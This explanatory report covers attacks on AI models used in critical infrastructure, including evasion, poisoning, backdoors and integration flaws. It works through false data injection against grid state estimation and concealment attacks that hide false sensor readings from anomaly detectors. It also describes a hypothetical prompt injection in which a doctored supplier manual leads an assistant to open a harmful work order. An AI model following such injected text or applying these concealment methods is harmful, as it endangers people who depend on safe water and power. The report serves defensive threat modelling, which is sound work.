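# Attacks on AI systems in critical processes: how they work and why developers miss them

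## What does AI do inside a critical process, and how can it be attacked?

A critical process is one whose failure endangers people or cuts off an essential service, such as water treatment, power supply, transport, medical care or payments. Many of these processes now include a machine-learning model, a program that learns its rules from past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The model may forecast demand, detect a failing pump, interpret a medical scan or advise the person on shift. An attacker can use the model to harm the process, either by making it give a wrong answer or by getting in through its connecting software. How much harm this does depends on the equipment the process runs on.

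### The machinery underneath

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. The 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts from the control loop, which needs a sensor, a controller and an actuator. When a plant adds chlorine to drinking water, for example, the sensor measures the concentration in the outgoing pipe. The controller compares that measurement with the set point, the value the operators want, and calculates how hard the dosing pump, the actuator, should run. The pump changes the chlorine level, the sensor measures it again and the cycle repeats. This is a closed loop, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. In an open loop, the pump follows fixed settings regardless of the chlorine level, and in manual mode a person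 does everything.

The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that switches pumps, valves and breakers. A water company may have PLCs in pumping stations many miles apart, so it needs software to monitor and control them all from one room. This software is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The SCADA server polls the remote sites at intervals, such as every five seconds or every minute, shows the values on the operators' screens, raises alarms and sends new set points back to the sites. A database called the historian stores past readings, and it is the obvious source of data for training a model on the plant.

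OT used to be hard to reach because it ran on its own hardware and protocols, isolated from other systems. According to NIST, ordinary computers and network standards have since replaced much of that equipment, which allowed remote access and connections to business systems and removed much of the isolation. Priorities still differ from those of an office, and OT engineers generally put safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality, because a wrong value in a PLC can open a valve rather than just corrupt a record.

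Attackers already exploit this equipment without AI, and these conventional attacks are the baseline for judging anything that AI adds. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least twelve US states. Many of the devices had default passwords or none, and should never have been on the internet. Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems* covers an April 2026 warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about intruders who tampered with PLC project files and altered the data on operators' screens.

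### Where the models sit

The most useful official overview of AI in critical processes is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other security agencies from the United States and six allied countries. It uses the long-standing Purdue model, which ranks a plant's computers by their distance from the physical equipment.

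| Level | What sits there | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Little itself; the devices supply readings on which models train |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | On some newer controllers, a small pre-trained model detects anomalies, balances load or helps to hold a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators |
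| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Models predict when equipment will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and company networks | Language models and AI agents help with business work; other models analyse plant and office data together, for example to find intruders |

Prediction and anomaly detection are therefore used mostly near the equipment. Large language models, which produce text in reply to text, are used mostly in the business layers, where they may work on data that the plant exports. The table includes both established and possible uses, so it can't be used to count actual deployments.

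Nobody seems to have counted how many critical processes use AI. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews official and academic accounts of AI in finance, water and energy. Scanning security logs for anomalies goes back to the 1990s, and these sectors have long used predictive models. The use of AI inside operational technology (OT) was still fairly limited, partly because operators feared errors, and the reported cases included no explicit example of generative AI there. Many of the accounts did not specify the type of AI. More recently, ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* relays a 2026 statement by the US National Security Agency that organisations are increasingly integrating AI into OT. According to CISA,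 some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, so a plant can acquire a model with a new controller without much of a decision by anyone on site.

Some critical processes, such as a bank's fraud detection or a hospital's scan reading, run on ordinary IT and control no industrial equipment. They still follow the same general pattern as industrial processes. A model evaluates incoming data, and a payment or a treatment depends on the result.

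### Training, inference and acting

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit past examples as closely as possible. After deployment, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model applies them to new data, a process called inference.

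An anomaly detector, a model trained on normal operation that raises an alarm when readings depart from it, is a simple example of both training and inference. In one common design, the model predicts the next value, *x̂*, from recent readings. When the true reading *x* arrives, the program raises an alarm if |*x* − *x̂*| is larger than a threshold *τ*. Training sets the parameters used to compute *x̂*, and usually *τ* as well. Inference repeats the prediction and comparison for each new reading.

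How a model's output is used matters as much as how the model computes it. CISA separates passive systems, which give recommendations that people handle through their usual procedures, from active ones, which influence control directly and in which problems can escalate before operators notice. The distinction is real but not firm, because people can come to rely on passive systems. CISA also warns that staff who rely on a model may miss whatever it misses and may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. An operator who has approved three hundred sensible recommendations in a row may not check the next one carefully. A model that only raises alarms can cause harm by failing to raise one.

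### An invented water works

The examples from here on use an imaginary water treatment plant. It takes water from a river, settles and filters it, adds chlorine and pumps it to a town. PLCs run the pumps and valves, SCADA brings the readings to a small control room, and a historian stores them. The plant uses three AI models.

An anomaly detector monitors the sensor readings and alerts the control room. It works at levels 2 and 3 in the table. Staff retrain it every month on data from the historian because the river changes with the seasons and pumps wear out. Without retraining, it would slowly lose accuracy, which engineers call drift.

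A dosing model at level 3 uses the quality of the incoming water to recommend how much of each chemical to add. An operator must approve the dose before SCADA sends it to the PLC as a new set point.

The third model is a language-model assistant in the office network, at level 4. It reads supplier manuals, answers maintenance questions and can open work orders, which send a technician to a piece of equipment. Because it can take actions through tools as well as produce text, it is an AI agent. It is the only one of the three models that can act without an operator's approval, although it is the furthest from the physical process.

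### Four kinds of attack

*Evasion* means altering a trained model's inputs so that it gives the wrong output. An input altered this way, often only slightly, is called an adversarial example. At the water works, an attacker who can change what some sensors report might stop the chlorine pump and feed the detector normal-looking readings.

*Poisoning* happens earlier and corrupts the data or updates from which a model learns. Here, an attacker who can write to the historian adds records that present abnormal values as normal, then waits for the monthly retraining. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular combination of pump speeds. The attacker must then act at both stages, first to plant the backdoor and later to trigger it.

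Language models have their own weakness, *prompt injection*, in which someone places instructions in text that the model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Vassilev and colleagues say this happens because these models "combine the data and instruction channels", so a manual and the user's request about it reach the model as one stream of text. They call the injection indirect when it comes from a third party who controls a document but never interacts with the application. A doctored supplier manual could lead the assistant to open a work order that takes a working chlorine sensor out of service.

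An *integration flaw* is a weakness in the software, permissions or network links that join a model to the rest of the system. For example, the detector's server may need only to read the historian but have an account that can also write to it, or the dosing model's vendor may keep a permanent remote connection into the control network for updates. An intruder can exploit either flaw without knowing anything about machine learning. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reasonably leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity, but a plant has to deal with these as well as attacks on the model. CISA warns that adding AI with links reachable from the internet can open new attack paths.

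One attack can make another easier. The excess write permission in the last example is what an attacker needs to poison the historian. CISA also points out that if operational data is gathered in one place for training, an intruder who steals it can plan a more precise attack on the equipment.

OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* describes attackers who use AI as a tool to find vulnerabilities or single out industrial controllers. These attacks differ from attacks on AI systems because their targets need not contain any AI.

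### How correct code gives a wrong answer

An ordinary software bug is a place where a program does something its author did not intend. If the PLC program at the waterworks confuses litres with cubic metres and overdoses the water, an engineer can find the faulty line in the code, correct it and run a test that would have caught the mistake. The vendor can then send the same correction to every customer.

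Suppose the anomaly detector expects 0.80 milligrams of chlorine per litre and raises an alarm when a reading differs from that by more than 0.10. An attacker has stopped the dosing pump, and the true value has fallen to 0.05, too little to disinfect the water properly, but the falsified sensor reading is 0.78. The program calculates a difference of 0.02 and raises no alarm. Both the subtraction and the comparison are correct, so an engineer could read every line of the code without finding a mistake.

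Poisoning also leaves no fault in the code. Suppose, for simplicity, that monthly retraining sets the threshold to the largest error in last month's records, which is normally 0.10. If an attacker adds a few records that differ from the prediction by 0.40, retraining raises the threshold to 0.40. Chlorine can then fall from 0.80 to 0.45 without an alarm, and this time every sensor reading is accurate. The program computed the threshold correctly from bad records, so the fix is to find those records and retrain without them.

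The simplest evasion attacks exploit a weakness that engineers knew about long before machine learning, since a PLC with no model in it will also dose wrongly if its sensor gives false readings. But an engineer wrote the PLC's rule and can list the conditions under which it opens a valve. A model's rule is spread over its parameters, sometimes millions of them, and nobody can list in advance the inputs on which it will go wrong. A good score on past data gives limited reassurance, because an attacker can choose inputs that the past data did not contain. Poisoning goes further and changes the rule itself, because the model learns from records that anyone with access can edit.

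Machine-learning systems also have weaker security guarantees than some cryptographic systems, which designers can prove secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that defenders adopt many protections because they appear to work in practice, so a new attack may defeat them.

Models also fail without an attacker. They drift, and they can make up plausible falsehoods if they are language models, which is one reason CISA's guidance says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. This makes failures harder for the control room to diagnose. If the detector at the water works misses a fault in March, the cause may be a winter flood that changed the river or someone's edits to the February records, and operators would see the same missing alarm in both cases.

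## Who would attack the model, and what could they reach?

A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. For example, whether edits to the February records explain a missed alarm in March depends on who could write to the historian in February. Without a threat model, every input to an AI model looks equally suspect, and a small water company can't guard them all. For an AI model inside a physical process, the threat model needs to cover the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and the physical limits on what anyone can fake.

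### Goal, knowledge, access and physics

For models that predict or classify, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into three kinds. An integrity violation makes the model give a wrong output, which leads to a wrong decision, such as a bad chlorine dose. An availability breakdown stops people from using the service. An attacker might feed the model inputs that take unusually long to compute or, more simply in a plant, trigger so many false alarms that the staff switch the detector off. A privacy compromise extracts the training data or the model itself.

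Attackers are classified by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, design and parameters. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey box covers the cases between, such as an attacker who knows which type of model the plant uses but not its parameters. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst possible opponent, while black-box attacks are the most practical because they use interfaces that exist for normal use. That is true of a cloud service that answers anyone's queries, but the anomaly detector at the water works has no public interface, so a stranger can't experiment on it.

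An attacker can learn more, though, by stealing a copy of the historian and using it to train a similar detector elsewhere. They can then look for readings that fool that detector and try them on the plant. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, a property called transferability.

Access means what the attacker can change or use. The NIST taxonomy lists six capabilities, most of which have a counterpart at the water works. An attacker who controls the training data can write to the historian. One who controls the running model's inputs can alter sensor readings, and one who controls the model can replace its file. Control of source code includes the outside libraries that the training program uses. Query access lets an attacker submit inputs and read the answers. The sixth item concerns labels, the tags that mark past records as normal or faulty, because some attackers can add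 records but cannot choose their tags.

Physics limits what an attacker can fake, because a plant's readings depend on one another. Suppose the tank of treated water has a floor area of 500 square metres, pumps bring in 100 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 300. The tank loses 200 cubic metres an hour, so its level falls by 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4 metres an hour. An attacker who wants to hide this can freeze the reported level at 3 metres, but after an hour the level calculated from the flow readings will be 2.6 metres. To stay hidden, the attacker must also falsify a flow meter, and then perhaps the readings for the pumps' power consumption and the pressure in the town's pipes, which may reach the control room through other PLCs. False readings also don't change the water itself, so a technician with a test kit or a household with a dry tap can expose the attack.

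Researchers in network security had the same problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe two projects in which methods developed for continuous data, such as images, did not transfer directly to network traffic because they produced examples that could not occur in practice.

### What NIST and MITRE provide

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, mainly provides a common language for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. It also reviews defences and their weaknesses, and NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides. It is voluntary, and it gives no advice on how much risk to accept, since that depends on the application. It explains what a poisoning attack requires, but not how likely anyone is to try one on a water works.

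MITRE, which runs federally funded research centres in the United States, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques drawn from real attacks and realistic demonstrations (MITRE, 2023). A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Security staff use ATLAS to assess threats and plan red-team exercises, in which colleagues play the attacker.

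Its most useful feature for a utility is a label for the strength of the evidence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- *Feasible* techniques have worked in research.
- *Demonstrated* techniques have worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system.
- *Realized* techniques have appeared in a real incident.

Readers can now filter the catalogue by these labels, and MITRE updates it every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

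The NIST taxonomy and ATLAS both have gaps. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) compared them for Japan's AI Safety Institute in *Securing AI Systems*. They found the NIST taxonomy thorough but repetitive, because it files one method under several goals. Model poisoning, for example, has three separate identifiers. They found ATLAS more practical, but it lacked some attacks known from research, such as inferring sensitive attributes of the training data. It did cover malicious code hidden in a model file, which the NIST taxonomy did not.

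Attackers often break into a plant's systems before they attack its model. To prepare for that break-in, the plant needs ATT&CK, the older MITRE catalogue of conventional attacks on which ATLAS is modelled. Its separate section for industrial control systems listed 78 techniques in the October 2026 release. That release also added the recent campaigns against US water utilities, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

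### Four attackers at the water works

The table applies the access part of the threat model to the imaginary plant. It assumes the plant has the weak points already described: a detector account that can write to the historian, an assistant that reads supplier manuals, and a vendor with a permanent connection into the control network.

| Attacker | Sensors | Files | Documents | Updates | Network links |
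|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote criminal | None, unless a PLC is on the open internet | Office files, after stealing a password | Can email or publish a false manual | None | Remote log-in pages and any exposed PLC |
| Insider, such as a technician | Can move, foul or miscalibrate any probe on the daily round | Historian records, through the detector's account | Manuals and maintenance notes that the assistant reads | Can install, delay or swap them | Already has an account inside the control network |
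| Supplier, or an intruder in its systems | Software and calibration of the devices it sells | The model file, and any plant data it keeps for training | The genuine manuals | Writes them | The permanent vendor connection |
| State-backed group | Those attached to any PLC it takes over | A stolen copy of the historian | False manuals, or genuine ones altered at the supplier | Only by breaking into a supplier | Exposed PLCs, stolen accounts and the vendor connection |

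A supplier that built the detector has white-box knowledge of it and the widest reach, because one altered update could affect every plant that bought the product. Few suppliers would do this on purpose, so the practical concern is an intruder in the supplier's systems. An insider at the plant has grey-box knowledge at most but understands the physics best, and can falsify a chlorine reading by putting the probe in a bucket of properly treated water.

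The remote criminal starts with the least access, but can still reach the language-model assistant without breaking into anything, because a false manual only has to look useful enough for someone to file it. Criminals mostly want money, so they are more likely to lock the staff out or steal data than to weaken the disinfection, and a model is a minor target for them.

State-backed groups can be patient. Officials suspected Iran-backed hackers of the 2026 water attacks (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, 2026). At the end of July, Turan reported that investigators were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity (*FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, 2026). A threat model shouldn't depend on who was responsible, since a criminal could have used the same exposed PLCs.

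### What outsiders can reach in practice

The water works is invented, so its table can't show how common such access is. The best available figures come from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey that compared the access published attacks assume with the access working systems allow. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry answered at least part of an anonymous 43-question survey, and 201 finished it. About half had models in production. Of the respondents' companies, 15.5% were in healthcare, 13.7% in cybersecurity and 4.8% in finance. The paper gives no share for water or power.

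The central questions asked whether a third party could reach four things:

| What a third party might reach | Open to third parties | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs to the running model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

Combining respondents' answers, the researchers found that a third party could meet the conditions for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases, or 34.6% without the requirement to know the model. Only 4.7% of respondents reported the access to both training data and live inputs that a backdoor requires.

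Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have too much access, most clearly in how much training data they can alter and how many queries they can make. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues used the share of data from public sources as a stand-in for what an outsider could alter, and estimated that at most about 11% of their survey respondents fell in that range. Most had either very little public data or a great deal. The attacks in 8 of 11 black-box evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that 4.8% of respondents set. Systems tended to allow either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number.

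Attacks that rely on unusual assumptions can still be dangerous. An attack that needs several hundred queries works on a system that doesn't limit them, and all six attack types the researchers examined were possible somewhere in the sample. Almost half of the respondents adapted models made by others, so a supplier, or someone who breaks into a supplier's systems, could attack through the model even if access to the training data is restricted.

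The survey also measures something narrower than a plant's risk. It asked what third parties could reach through channels the respondents knew about, so its percentages leave out an intruder with a stolen password or a technician with a grudge. The researchers warn that real threat levels may be higher. The survey's stand-in for poisoning risk also fits a plant badly. The detector at the water works learns from the plant's own historian and uses no public data, so by this measure an outsider could alter 0% of its training data. But anyone with the detector's account could alter as much of that data as they liked, limited only by the chance that someone noticed.

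### Do attackers use the methods that researchers study?

Many published attacks also depend on a particular calculation. A gradient shows how much a small change in each input would move a model's output, and an attacker who knows the parameters can follow it step by step until the answer flips. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers use simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. (What developers themselves say about this is a separate body of evidence.)

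Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing pages, the fake websites that collect people's passwords. The model had marked thousands of pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Their presentation gives the number as 9,000 for July 2022, while the NIST summary of the work gives 4,600. The researchers found 100 pages in this group that evaded the model with old tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

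This is good evidence that crude methods work against a commercial model, but weaker evidence that nobody uses refined ones, because the researchers looked only at pages the model was unsure about. A page that fooled it completely would have passed as harmless and never reached the analysts. An incident database is limited in a similar way, since it can only hold failures that someone noticed. The presentation's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

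Apruzzese and colleagues make a stronger argument about the money and effort that attacks require. Attackers choose the method that takes the least to reach their objective, and researchers have mostly measured this in queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise, so the query count left out most of the effort. Only three of the 88 papers they found on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

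Later work has extended and qualified the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to models that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients or query it, so blind, simple changes to the traffic are the more practical threat. A plant's anomaly detector is in much the same position. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can also do without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping whichever works best. That takes many attempts and some feedback. A stranger would get neither from the running detector at the water works, but would get both from a copy trained on stolen historian data.

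Attacks may also be starting to require less skilled labour. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. If AI tools take over part of the work, attackers may find it worthwhile to use methods that were too laborious in 2022.

### Why would an intruder bother with the model?

The same reasoning leads to the strongest objection to worrying about these attacks. An attacker who already controls a plant's sensors can usually control its pumps too, and so can stop the chlorine without having to fool the model.

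The 2026 attacks on US water systems support the objection, because they required no knowledge of machine learning. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes how attackers reached PLCs over the internet and locked operators out by changing the devices' passwords and network addresses. Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, and one treatment plant in Minnesota went offline for a few hours. According to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026), CISA counted more than 100 exposed water systems that hackers had targeted in July alone, and some communities had to boil their water.

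A lockout is easy to notice, however, and operators can respond by running the plant by hand. Weak disinfection harms people only if it lasts long enough for unsafe water to reach them, so an attacker who wants to cause that harm has to avoid detection. Some intruders do try to hide. In a CISA advisory summarised by Mondaq, attackers disabled shutdown and alarm logic as well as falsifying operators' screens, which left equipment in an unsafe state without warning staff.

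Those attackers hid by changing displays and controller programs, which supports the objection as much as it answers it. A detector that reads the same falsified values may raise no alarm, without any extra effort from the intruder. The intruder needs to study the model only if the detector also compares readings from equipment the intruder doesn't control, as in the example of the tank and the flow meters. Staying hidden then requires evading the model, which takes more effort when the detector is better.

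The effects of poisoning can also outlast the break-in. Resetting passwords and reloading the PLC programs does not repair a threshold learned from false records. In the earlier example, where each retraining uses only the previous month, the inflated threshold of 0.40 lasts until clean records replace the bad ones. If the detector learned from the past twelve months, the same few records would keep the threshold high for a year. The high threshold harms nobody until the attacker returns and lowers the chlorine, or an ordinary fault occurs that the detector now misses.

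The objection is weakest for attackers who never controlled the sensors. Someone can send a false manual to the assistant, or alter an update at the supplier, without first gaining access to the plant. An intruder who can write to the historian from the office network but can't reach any PLC can't stop a pump directly, so the model is their route to the process.

The objection is right about an attacker who commands the PLCs and wants immediate disruption, the kind of attack US water utilities reported in July 2026. It is partly right about an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because falsifying the displays may be enough. It is wrong where the attacker can reach the model's data, documents or updates but not the machinery. For each row of the table, a plant can ask what the attacker could do with the same access if the model did not exist. If the damage would be just as bad, the plant should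 spend its money on closing off that access, and should secure a PLC on the open internet before doing any work on the detector.

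## How can false sensor readings get past a model that watches a plant?

An intruder who wants to hide a change to a plant has to send readings that agree with one another, as the example of the draining tank showed. Power-grid engineers had for decades caught faulty meters by checking for that kind of agreement. In 2009, three computer scientists proved in a few lines of algebra that someone who knows how the check works can pass it. Later attacks on machine-learning detectors use the same idea.

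### The power-grid case

A control centre needs to know how power is flowing through the whole grid, but every meter is slightly wrong and none measures the grid's condition directly. A program therefore uses all the readings together to work out the most likely condition, a process called state estimation. The state variables it estimates are mostly voltage angles, which show how far the alternating voltage at one point runs ahead of the voltage at another. Power flows according to these differences. Operators use the results to decide, for example, whether to run one generator harder in case another fails.

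Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, attacked a simplified linear version of this calculation, which engineers use because the full equations are slow to solve. It assumes that

z = Hx + e

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, *x* is the list of *n* state variables and *e* is the list of small meter errors. *H* is a table with one row for each meter, showing how that meter's reading depends on the state variables. Its numbers come from the power grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. A power grid normally has more meters than state variables, so the program can check the readings against one another.

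The program picks the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

*W* gives the more precise meters more weight. The program then calculates what the meters should have shown if the estimate were right, *Hx̂*, and subtracts that from the actual readings to get the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*. The residual's size, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If it exceeds a threshold *τ*, some readings are probably bad. Engineers set *τ* from the meters' known errors, so that good readings have only a small, chosen probability of producing a residual above it.

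Suppose an attacker wants the control centre to believe that the state has shifted by *c*. The attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, and the new estimate is

x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two *Hc* terms cancel, so the residual doesn't change, however large *c* is. The false readings match what the meters would have shown if the grid really had shifted by *c*. Engineers already had methods for catching several related bad readings, but Liu and colleagues pointed out that all of them are based on this same residual test, so the attack passes them too.

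A small example shows the cancellation. Two identical power lines run side by side, so each carries the same power, *x* megawatts. One meter measures the first line, another measures the second and a third measures the total, so *H* = (1, 1, 2). The readings are 10, 10 and 20. If all three meters are equally precise, the best estimate is

x̂ = (1×10 + 1×10 + 2×20) ÷ (1² + 1² + 2²) = 60 ÷ 6 = 10

The meters should then show 10, 10 and 20. They do, so the residual is 0. An attacker adds (2, 2, 4), which is *H* times 2, and the readings become 12, 12 and 24. The estimate is now 72 ÷ 6 = 12 and the residual is still 0. The control centre therefore overestimates the power on each line by a fifth.

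An attacker who changes only the first reading, from 10 to 12, is more likely to be detected. The estimate becomes 62 ÷ 6 ≈ 10.33, so the meters should show 10.33, 10.33 and 20.67. The differences are 1.67, −0.33 and −0.67, and the size of the residual is about 1.83. The program would raise an alarm if its threshold were 1, but not if it were 2. In the second case, the attacker would have moved the estimate by a third of a megawatt by changing one meter's reading. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer article with the same title, call attacks that exploit the tolerance allowed by the threshold generalised false data injection.

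### How many meters, and what else?

In the small example, the attacker must control all three meters, because every nonzero multiple of (1, 1, 2) changes all three readings. In general, Liu and colleagues proved that an undetectable change always exists if the attacker controls more than *m* − *n* meters (two in this example).

Large grids can be much easier to attack than that rule suggests. Each state variable affects only the meters near it, so most of the numbers in *H* are zero. In a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to put a chosen error into one state variable had to tamper with only 10 meters in most cases. If any variable would do, an ordinary PC took about a tenth of a second to find four meters that would work.

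The attacker also has to know *H*, which is normally available only in the control centre and changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures. Many of the meters are in physically protected substations. Liu and colleagues say that these are strong requirements, and that experienced operators might notice something odd in the results. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the attack's effect on them. They tested the attack only in simulations.

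### From equations to learned detectors

An attacker at the water works, as in the grid, has to find false readings that the anomaly detector will accept. But the rule for which readings pass is spread across the parameters of a neural network rather than set by a matrix *H*.

The detector described earlier predicts a reading and compares it with the real one. Another common design checks all the sensors at once. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Engineers train it only on normal operation, so it reproduces normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. If *dᵢ* is the difference between sensor *i*'s reading and the network's version of it, the score for *n* sensors is

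ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ n

The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold *θ*. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a detector in which *θ* is the 99.5th percentile of the scores on the training data. This detector also averages the score over the last few time steps to reduce false alarms.

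Because the score is an average of squared errors, the attacker doesn't have to make every sensor look right. Suppose four sensors have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, in scaled units, and the threshold is 0.05. The score is 0.28 ÷ 4 = 0.07, so the alarm sounds. If the attacker controls only the fourth sensor and cuts its error to 0.3 with a false reading, the score falls to 0.12 ÷ 4 = 0.03 and the alarm stays off.

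Falsifying one sensor's reading can also stop alarms on other sensors. The detector's network computes each output from all the inputs, so a false value for one sensor changes its predictions for the rest. In one case from *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019), an attack meant to drain a tank set off alarms on four sensors. Altering only the tank's level reading stopped all four alarms. The flow readings were still accurate, but the false level moved the detector's predictions for those flows close enough to the real values to avoid an alarm.

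### What the first experiments found

Erba and colleagues used two water-distribution data sets. BATADAL comes from a simulation with 43 variables, and WADI comes from a physical testbed in Singapore, from which they used 82 sensors. Before any concealment, the detector's recall, the share of the time under attack that it flags, was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, so it already missed about a third of that time.

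Researchers have tested two ways of hiding an attack from the detector. A white-box attacker finds the sensor whose reading differs most from what the detector expects, tries other values within that sensor's normal range, and repeats this until the anomaly score is low enough. A black-box attacker records normal traffic, trains an autoencoder on it, and uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The black-box attacker never queries the detector, since a failed attempt could set off the alarm.

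With control of only 4 of the 82 testbed sensors, the white-box method cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The black-box method was weaker but needed little preparation. With control of every testbed sensor, it cut recall to 0.31, and it still worked when the attacker had recorded only 16 hours of normal operation. An attacker who could see and change only the sensors on one PLC reduced recall to 0.45 on the testbed and 0.39 in the simulation. A state-backed group with a stolen copy of the historian has more than enough data for this attack.

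Zizzo and colleagues attacked a detector that works by prediction, using a long short-term memory network, which is designed for sequences of data. They used recordings from SWaT, a small physical water treatment plant for research, where other researchers had carried out 36 attacks such as overflowing tanks and bursting pipes. Zizzo and colleagues counted 34 because two pairs ran together. Their attacker had a copy of the detector and an accurate model of how the plant behaves.

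| What the detector monitors | Attacks it caught | Of those, attacks then hidden | Average number of sensors or devices altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sensors with continuous readings | 24 of 34 | 23 | 2.87 |
| 26 sensors and devices, including pumps that are on or off | 29 of 34 | 27 | 3.74 |

The researchers' simplest method feeds the detector's own predictions back to it as if they were sensor readings. This requires a copy of the detector but no knowledge of the plant's physics. Where that wasn't enough, they adjusted the false readings over the whole length of the attack. To imitate an attacker who doesn't have the exact model, they retrained the detector from scratch with the same data and design. The retrained detector still missed 18 of the 23 hidden attacks on continuous sensors and 15 of the 27 on the larger set.

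These results support the earlier warning about good scores on past data, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion from them. The paper also notes that most industrial research has studied evasion rather than corrupted training data, which is a separate problem. The first column of results in the table shows that the 12-sensor detector missed 10 of the 34 attacks even when nobody was trying to deceive it, so an intruder would not have needed machine learning to get past it in those cases.

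Zizzo and colleagues also had to leave out the chemical sensors, because some of those readings in the SWaT data drifted so far between the training and test periods that normal operation looked abnormal. They kept only flows, levels, pumps and valves. This is a problem for the water works, where chlorine is the most important reading.

### Why a plant is harder to fool than an image classifier

Most early research on adversarial examples dealt with images, where an attacker can usually change every pixel a little and the main limit is that a person shouldn't notice. In a plant, an attacker can change the readings of a few sensors by any amount, but is limited by the process and its timing.

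False readings have to agree with the other readings across the plant. In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded while the plant was running normally. When Erba and colleagues replayed every sensor, the model's recall fell to 0 in the simulation and 0.07 on the testbed. When they replayed only some of the sensors in the simulation, the old readings didn't match the live ones, and recall usually rose above its original level until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 sensors. However, replaying the sensors on a single PLC lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.36 in the simulation, though only from 0.68 to 0.64 on the testbed, so their conclusion that replay fails below about 95% of sensors is too strong.

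False readings also have to be consistent over time. The detector uses recent history to make its predictions, so each false value affects the predictions that later values must match, and the attacker can't go back and correct it. This made the attack by Zizzo and colleagues harder both to calculate and to carry out. Each adjustment to the false readings changed the predictions they had to match, so a step meant to reduce the error often increased it.

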